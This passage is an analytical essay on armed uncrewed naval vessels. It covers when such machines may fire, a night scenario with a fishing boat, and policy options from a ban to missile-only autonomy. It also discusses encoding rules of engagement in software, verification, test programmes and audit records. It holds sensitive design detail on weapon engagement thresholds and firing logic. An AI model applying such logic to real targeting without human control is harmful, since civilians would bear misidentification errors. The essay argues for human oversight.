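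A better reply is that the guard boat may be guarding people. If it stands between an attacker and a tanker with 25 crew, the relevant right is the protection of others, and the threshold depends on the tanker's crew. This is correct, but the machine must then judge whether the contact threatens the tanker rather than the guard boat. A fishing boat that comes close to the guard boat but will pass well clear of the tanker is not a reason to fire. An uncrewed guard boat can also get in the way and let the attacker hit it, which a commander would hesitate to order a crew to do.

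Under the handbook, self-defence includes pursuing a force that still shows hostile intent. A machine should not have this authority, because once a contact is moving away from the people it threatened, a person has time to decide what to do.

### A fishing boat at night

An armed uncrewed boat is patrolling the high seas at night, in peacetime. It has a working link to a supervisor and nothing nearby to guard. Its radar detects a small contact four nautical miles away, heading straight for it at 12 knots with no lights and no AIS signal. The contact is a fishing boat with a flat battery, but neither the software nor the supervisor has identified it. The times in the table assume that the patrol boat stays where it is.

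| Distance (nautical miles) | Time left | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 min | Track the contact, label it unknown, check that its own lights are on, and alert the supervisor |
| 3 | 15 min | Search with an infrared camera and ask by radio who is there |
| 2 | 10 min | Turn aside and watch whether the contact follows |
| 1 | 5 min | Use its siren and searchlight while the supervisor speaks over a loudspeaker |
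| 0.5 | 2 min 30 sec | Leave at full speed |
| 0.1 | 30 sec | Keep avoiding a collision, lock its weapon and prepare to erase its codes |

Its own software is not allowed to fire at any of these distances. The supervisor has four reasons for suspicion: no lights, no AIS, no answer and a closing course. The first three are absences, and the flat battery explains them all. Fishermen steer a course like this every day. The supervisor has no positive evidence from even one source, and the contact is still unknown.

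The turn at two miles is the most useful step. The handbook suggests changing course and speed to see whether a contact keeps up an attack profile. If the fishing boat carries straight on, its crew probably haven't noticed the patrol boat. If it follows, they may be hostile, curious or hoping for a tow. Either way, the patrol boat can leave. At 30 knots it pulls away from the fishing boat at 18 knots, so a gap of half a mile grows to two miles in five minutes. The supervisor has no good reason to order warning shots, because a sleeping crew would not see them and they could hit someone.

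Now suppose the patrol boat is guarding an anchored tanker half a mile behind it, and the contact speeds up to 35 knots when it is one mile away. It will reach the patrol boat in 1 minute 43 seconds and the tanker 51 seconds later. The speed is the first positive sign, but it isn't enough by itself, because smugglers and some fishermen have fast boats too. The machine may move into the contact's path, and the supervisor, who has been watching for 15 minutes, has to decide whether to fire at the contact's engine. A camera picture of a boat with no nets and nobody on deck would be a strong reason to fire.

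If the supervisor doesn't respond, the machine may block the contact but not shoot, so the tanker could be hit. This risk is real, as the deaths aboard the MKD Vyom and the USS Cole show. Adding a second supervisor would reduce it more safely than allowing the machine to fire.

### Four positions

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The UN human rights office says that without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. The case for prohibition is strong at sea, because the eight rules protect a fishing crew only if navies adopt them, programmers encode them correctly and commanders don't loosen them. Real rules of engagement are secret,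 so outsiders can't check any of this.

A ban has a similar weakness, because a boat that needs human approval looks the same as one that does not. It is also unclear whether a weapon that aims at a boat targets the people in it. If it does, the ban covers attacks on nearly every crewed ship and aircraft but still allows defences against missiles, which would be a sensible limit.

**Human approval of every engagement** would have protected the fishing boat with little downside, since the patrol boat had time and could leave. In a large raid, approval is too slow. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes ten seconds, the officer can approve engaging only six of them in that time.

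**Human supervision** copes with the raid. But if the supervisor is distracted, the weapon fires, whereas a weapon that needs approval would wait. Work expects better software to reduce misidentification. If he is right, supervised machines could eventually be safer for civilians than crews are. But nobody has published evidence of this for crowded waters, and someone supervising ten boats will often be looking at a different one when a boat is about to fire.

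The last position is **bounded autonomy against missiles only**, under which people decide everything else. It is attractive because a missile has nobody on board. The limit can't depend on the computer's label, because the Tornado's crew died when a computer labelled their jet a missile. The machine should fire on its own only at contacts whose measured flight no civilian aircraft could match. For example, the rule might require a contact to be supersonic, or to be flying below 200 feet over open water at more than 350 knots. Airliners would then be safe even if the software misclassified them, though a friendly fighter flying low and fast would still be at risk.

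I think this is the best of the four for places with civilian traffic, when combined with human approval for any contact that could have people on board. It is weakest against slow attack drones that resemble light aircraft, because a person would have to approve every shot, even in a large raid. A defender would need to train enough people to do that and clear light aircraft from the sky beforehand, and some drones would still get through.

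## Putting the rules into software and testing them

Commanders write rules of engagement in ordinary language, so somebody has to turn them into code before a machine can follow them. No program can yet do this reliably on its own, so a programmer has to interpret each rule. Even for road traffic rules, which are public and fairly precise, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) found no fully automated way to turn the text into logic that a computer can run.

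### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. In *Cutting the Cord*, a student paper at the US Air War College, Trsek (2014) argues that pilots already follow such a tree when they fire at aircraft they cannot see, and that a machine could follow it too. Trsek, a former F-15 pilot, was proposing an idea rather than reporting on a working system.

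The program uses data that sensors can measure, such as a contact's height, speed, heading, IFF replies, point of origin and type of radar. It compares these with limits taken from the rules of engagement. It also compares its confidence in the identification with a minimum that commanders choose, which can differ by type of target. It then returns either permission to fire or a refusal, and the weapon does not fire if the contact misses a threshold. In Trsek's view, a commander who accepts a lower threshold is responsible for the extra risk.

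One of Trsek's examples shows the weak point. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Trsek had not seen the pilots' exact rules, but assumes they had to establish at least four things: no sign that the aircraft were friendly, evidence that they were hostile, a position inside the no-fly zone, and a clear field of fire. The helicopters had responded correctly to one encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) signal but not to later ones. The pilots flew past to identify them visually and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, partly because their external fuel tanks looked like weapons pods.

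That one mistake seemed to settle the first three questions at once. A single error is enough to make a four-question tree go wrong if the answers depend on the same observation. Trsek thinks a machine with better optics might have recognised the helicopters, and would have made the required call to a commander that the pilots skipped. But he accepts that if its sensors had made the same error, it would have fired too.

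### Mission orders that people and machines can read

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have spent decades working on orders that both an officer and an uncrewed vehicle can read. Brutzman, Blais and Wu describe the current method, which they developed with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020).

A planner uses the mission's goals, its constraints and the vehicle's capabilities to divide the mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, such as the vehicle being about to break a constraint, and each outcome leads to a specified next phase. Software then translates the orders into the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and checks them for gaps and contradictions. Planners run the checked orders in simulation before a vehicle carries them out.

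A mission has a limited number of possible courses, so a computer can test them all. If a mission has eight phases with three outcomes each, and no phase repeats, there are at most 3^8 = 6,561 sequences to run. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that after such exhaustive testing, the officer who approves the orders can reasonably accept legal responsibility for errors in them.

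The 2020 report applies the method to four naval scenarios:

- **Sailor overboard.** The vehicle finds a sailor close to the ship and tracks him until rescuers arrive.
- **Lifeboat.** It does the same for a lifeboat over the horizon, where it may lose contact with its commander.
- **Pirates.** It warns off boats attacking a merchant ship, and may attack them only if a person orders it.
- **Hospital ship.** An enemy makes a warship's electronic signals come from a hospital ship.

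In one version of the hospital ship scenario, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the orders require the vehicle to compare the signals with other information and ask a person to confirm the target, so it reports a threat and searches for the real culprit. The comparison is a good argument for human confirmation but shows little about whether software could recognise the deception by itself. The researchers mainly compared two flow charts, and they wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the method on all the missions.

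The ontology's weak point is its logic. Its rules allow a vehicle to perform a mission only if it can recognise every constraint and accomplish every goal, but according to Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, the logic cannot express either requirement. An order not to attack fishing boats could therefore pass the check even if the vehicle cannot tell a fishing boat from an attack boat. The presentation lists 12 types of goal, including "Attack", "Jam" and "Patrol". None is for identifying or warning a contact, though Brutzman expected to add more types.

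### A separate program with a veto

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon. It compares the planned action and the available information about the target with a list of prohibitions and orders. It lets the weapon fire only if no rule forbids the attack and an order requires it.

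Later versions also evaluate the results of an action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor that predicts the probable results of each available action and then discards the less ethical actions.

The best recent measurements come from a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues put nine rules for the robot in a separate program (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). In 750 test cases, the program added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which would be acceptable for most decisions about a ship or aircraft. The researchers warn that their rules may not cover every situation that matters.

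Each rule in the notation has the form "if this, then that, unless", followed by exceptions. When several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence, which would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a rule tells a patrol boat to hold fire if a contact is unknown. If an officer adds "unless it is within half a mile, in which case fire" at the end, the boat would fire on an unknown contact at that range, even though nobody has deleted the original protection.

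Some newer proposals are for military systems. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes a machine-readable policy for a program that helps plan drone missions. The policy forbids the program to use weapons on its own, requires it to refer target designations to a higher authority, and provides for an unalterable log of overrides. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the checker. In its simulation of a guarded checkpoint, a search program finds the three policies closest in wording to a command, one model plans a response, and another checks the plan. Solanki and colleagues report that the best of four models had a 100% success rate and took about four seconds.

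That design is a poor choice for a weapon because the checker is the same model as the planner with different instructions, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. If the search misses the relevant policy, the checker may not receive it either. A short program with fixed rules would be less flexible but much easier to test.

Even a well-written veto can fail if it relies on the same track as the planner. If the track mislabels an airliner as a missile, a program that checks the plan against the track will approve the shot. The checker therefore needs some information of its own, such as a separate feed of civilian flights.

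### Encoding one rule

Take the rule that a machine may not use force against an unknown contact. A programmer in a hurry might write:

hostile = NOT friendly AND NOT civilian

unlock the weapon if hostile

A rule that classifies a contact as hostile if it is neither friendly nor civilian can misclassify an airliner, because many programs have only the values true and false and treat anything they have no record of as false. Prolog, one of the languages that the naval researchers use for missions, normally does this. If an airliner's transponder has failed, the program finds no matching flight and sets "civilian" to false. The airliner has not answered the IFF query either, so "friendly" is also false. The program then classifies the airliner as hostile, although the aircraft is only unidentified.

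Translating an order from one formal language to another can even change its meaning. OWL, the language of the naval ontology, treats a missing fact as unknown, while Prolog treats it as false. An order could pass the ontology's checks and then behave differently in Prolog, unless the programmers allow for this.

The first correction is to allow a third truth value, unknown. The opposite of unknown is unknown, and "A AND B" is true if both are true, false if either is false, and unknown otherwise. For the silent airliner, "civilian" is now unknown, so "hostile" is either unknown or false.

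That is not enough, because the programmer still has to decide what the weapon does when the answer is unknown. The instruction "lock the weapon if hostile is false" would leave it unlocked in that case, so the instruction has to be "unlock the weapon only if hostile is true".

It is also a mistake to define an enemy as whatever is left after removing friends and civilians. A search that finds no matching flight does not prove that an aircraft is military. The corrected version instead asks two independent sources, A and B, for positive evidence, such as a mounted gun. Each source returns true if it finds such evidence, false if it had a good view and found none, and unknown if it could not look. "Hostile" is then:

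- true if A and B are both true, and neither "civilian" nor "friendly" is true;
- false if "civilian" or "friendly" is true, and neither A nor B is true;
- unknown in every other case, including when the evidence conflicts.

The table compares the two versions, assuming that the other rules would allow a shot.

| Contact | Careless version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner that matches a listed flight | Hold | Hold |
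| Airliner with a failed transponder | Fire | Hold |
| Airliner after the link to the flight list has failed | Fire | Hold |
| Boat with a mounted gun on camera and a rocket launch on radar | Fire | Fire |
| Attacker in an ordinary fishing skiff | Fire | Hold |

The careless version does better in the last row, so a test that counted only the attackers stopped would favour it.

Each value also needs a time limit, after which it returns to "unknown" unless the sensors renew it. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes had no such limit.

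### What a proof can and cannot show

The rule has four inputs (A, B, "civilian" and "friendly") with three possible values each, so a computer can instantly check all 3^4 = 81 combinations. The corrected version unlocks the weapon in four of them, and the careless version unlocks it in 36. In 32 of those 36, there is no positive evidence from at least one source.

Engineers can do something similar for much larger programs with model checking, which explores everything a program could do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions. That part is tested with every possible combination of incoming information, without a model of the outside world. This can prove that the system never chooses an action that is unsafe according to its own information, but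 it can't rule out unsafe outcomes.

For a patrol boat, such a proof could establish that the weapon never fires at a contact the software has recorded as unknown, but not that it never fires at a fishing boat. If conditions A and B rely on the same faulty track, both may be true for an airliner, and the missile will hit it even though the software has followed the rule.

The method works on real regulations. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a project that encoded Britain's Rules of the Air and checked that a program making a pilot's decisions always obeyed them.

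Engineers can also prove the wrong property. If they check only that the weapon never fires at a contact recorded as civilian, the careless version passes in all 81 combinations, because it fires only when "civilian" is false or unknown. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) distinguishes between proving that a program follows its rules and establishing that the rules are right, and recommends checking specific scenarios for the second task. Testing the weapon's response to an airliner with a dead transponder would expose the fault here.

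Image classifiers are much harder to check. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, which is too many to test. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal proof as unrealistic for complete, complex systems and predicts that learning will be particularly difficult to verify. Proof is therefore useful for the short program that controls the weapon, but the sensors and classifiers that supply its data need testing.

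### A test programme

Brutzman and colleagues recommend that navies qualify uncrewed vehicles much as they qualify sailors. To do this, navies would run simulations with real hardware connected, replay missions and study the logs. A programme for a machine that works near civilian traffic could include six tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What it would show | What would count as failing |
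|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded ADS-B and AIS traffic | How the software labels ordinary traffic | It unlocks the weapon, or gives more "hostile" or "unknown" labels than a limit fixed beforehand |
| Reconstruction of past shootdowns | Whether the rules would have spared those aircraft | It unlocks the weapon |
| Missing and false signals | Whether silence or one false signal can make a contact hostile | A civilian contact becomes hostile |
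| Lost link | Whether the machine makes its weapon safe | It fires on an approval that has expired |
| Breaking off an attack | How fast new evidence stops an attack | It fires after the permitted reaction time, or fails to divert a missile that it could divert |
| Real traffic under a human hold | How the whole system copes with real conditions | It would have fired at a civilian contact, even if a person stopped it |

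A machine that never fired would pass all six, so testers have to mix in realistic attacks and set a minimum share of them that the machine must recognise.

**Replay** needs radar and camera recordings from the same hours as the broadcasts, because the boats that are hardest to identify don't broadcast. Testers can also hide a known fishing boat's AIS signal from the software and check how it classifies the boat from the remaining data. Replay tests how the software identifies ships but not how it challenges them, because a recorded ship can't turn in response.

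Testers should replay past shootdowns once with accurate data and again with the errors that misled the crew. For Iran Air 655, they would add the false military code and then the false descent. Airliners also descend, so the software would have at most one piece of positive evidence and should still hold fire. For Flight 752, they would rotate every radar bearing by 105 degrees, and the software should raise an alarm. Developers know these cases and may tune the software to pass them, so testers should also vary the routes, speeds and aircraft types without telling the developers.

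Testers can check how the software handles missing signals even when nobody knows what a contact really was. They run the same track with and without its transponder signal. Losing the signal may change the label from civilian to unknown, but should never change it to hostile. For false signals, testers can start with the hospital ship scenario. They should also give an attacker a tanker's AIS identity and check whether the machine detects the conflict and alerts a person.

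Lost-link tests should cut the connection at every stage, including between an officer's approval and the shot. Testing what happens when the link returns is just as important, because a delayed message might contain permission to attack a contact that has since turned away. If an officer has already approved an anti-missile mode for a fixed period, the test should check that the mode ends on time.

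To test whether the system breaks off an attack, testers change the evidence about the target just before the first shot, between two shots and while a missile is in flight. If the system takes two seconds to react, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 600 metres in that time. The test between shots matters most, as the second missile fired at Flight 752 showed.

In the live trial, testers should physically disconnect the weapon, and only a person should be able to send a challenge. Observers in boats or aircraft identify the contacts independently, and the software records when it would have fired. Testers have to count all of those decisions, including any that a supervisor overrides, or an alert supervisor will hide the system's errors.

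A live trial with no errors is still limited evidence. In 30 days at 2,000 contacts a day, the machine would meet 60,000 contacts. By the 3/n rule, an error-free trial would show at best that the error rate is probably below one in 20,000, which could still mean one error every ten days.

### Changing the rules in service

The rules will change after testing because enemies change their tactics and commanders change their orders. Keeping the rules in separate programs makes them easy to change. De Sanctis and colleagues could add or remove rules without altering the robot's main software. This is convenient, but it also means that an officer could loosen a weapon's rules in minutes.

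The software should let subordinates tighten rules but not loosen them. A boat's supervisor could shrink the area in which the boat may fire, but enlarging it would require a digitally signed order from the commander who issued the rule and a second signature from someone who has checked the code. A signature shows who approved a change, but not whether that person had the authority to do so. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make a similar point about AI agents in general, and propose registering each agent under an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal documents as it acts.

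The amount of retesting should depend on the change:

- **A tighter limit**, such as a smaller area or a shorter patrol, needs a rerun of the formal check and can take effect the same day.
- **A looser limit or a new exception** also needs the replays, the past shootdowns and the tests with missing and false signals.
- **A new classifier or sensor** needs the whole programme, including the live trial.

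Settings and data files, such as the IFF codes that the Patriot battery in Kuwait lacked in 2003, count as changes too.

Testers should also run the old and new versions on the same recordings, and a person should review every contact for which only the new version would unlock the weapon. If there are thousands of these contacts, the update is probably not ready.

In a war where drones change every few weeks, a month-long live trial for each new classifier may be too slow. The navy could install the new version early but only let it advise a person until it passes the trial. The drawback is that a person would have to approve shots at the newest threats, which the crew has the least experience with.

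### What to record and who may read it

After a wrong engagement, investigators need to know what the sensors detected, what the software made of it, and what the people involved saw and did. The machine should therefore record:

- the raw radar, camera and radio data, as well as the labels;
- every change in a value such as "civilian", with its time and source;
- the exact versions of the software, rules and settings;
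- every challenge, reply, order and approval, including messages that failed to arrive;
- what the supervisor's screen showed.

Four cameras recording at five megabits a second each produce about 216 gigabytes a day, which fits on a small drive. Sending all of it over a weak radio link is much harder. The boat therefore needs a recorder that can survive an explosion and float, and it should transmit at least its decisions as it makes them.

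Brutzman and colleagues suggest keeping signed orders and messages in a distributed ledger, with matching copies in several places, so that gaps and alterations show up. In their example, an enemy captures an uncrewed vehicle and uses it to attack a friendly or neutral ship. The ledger would show that the vehicle's commander never ordered the attack. This would convince the navy, but outsiders may suspect the navy controls every copy.

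Investigators should be able to understand most of the rules by reading them. Brutzman and colleagues argued in 2013 that people who are not programmers can read orders written in a suitably structured language, which helps in reviews and court cases. Classifiers are harder to understand. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article, objects that such systems produce scores without reasons that a court could examine. Investigators can partly get around this with experiments. If a classifier labeled a trawler an attack boat and the crew was killed, they can run the recorded image through the same version again with the wake removed and see whether the label changes. This might identify the fault that led to the deaths, though it would not explain everything the classifier does.

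The article calls for independent investigations with binding access, modelled on civil aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the states of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. This arrangement works well when everyone involved wants to find a technical fault, but it worked badly for Flight 752 because Iran's investigators treated the conduct of Iran's own military as outside their scope.

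Militaries have good reason to keep some numbers secret. If an inquiry published the speed above which a boat is treated as suspicious, attackers would stay just below it. But this doesn't justify withholding the whole record. The American report on the Vincennes omitted a lot, yet it showed outsiders that the airliner had been climbing.

A workable compromise would be an investigating body outside the chain of command, with security clearance and a legal right to the full record. It would publish what the aircraft or ship did, which rules the software applied and which safeguard failed, but not the exact thresholds. Where possible, an expert from the victims' country or a neutral state should also see the evidence. In wartime a navy will not show its software to an enemy, so some families would have to wait years for answers.

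A navy could make it harder to alter its records undetected by computing a hash of them each day and lodging it with a neutral body. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the file's contents. Years later, investigators could check that the file they receive matches the hash, but they could not tell whether the navy had left something out before computing it.

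People's testimony needs different protection. According to Trsek, the F-15 pilot who misidentified the helicopters in the Black Hawk shootdown received immunity in exchange for his testimony. Investigators can read a machine's log without offering immunity, but the programmer who chose a threshold and the officer who loosened it may not talk freely if they expect to go to prison. Civil aviation separates the safety inquiry from any prosecution, and navies should do the same, as long as prosecutors can still get the machine's records.
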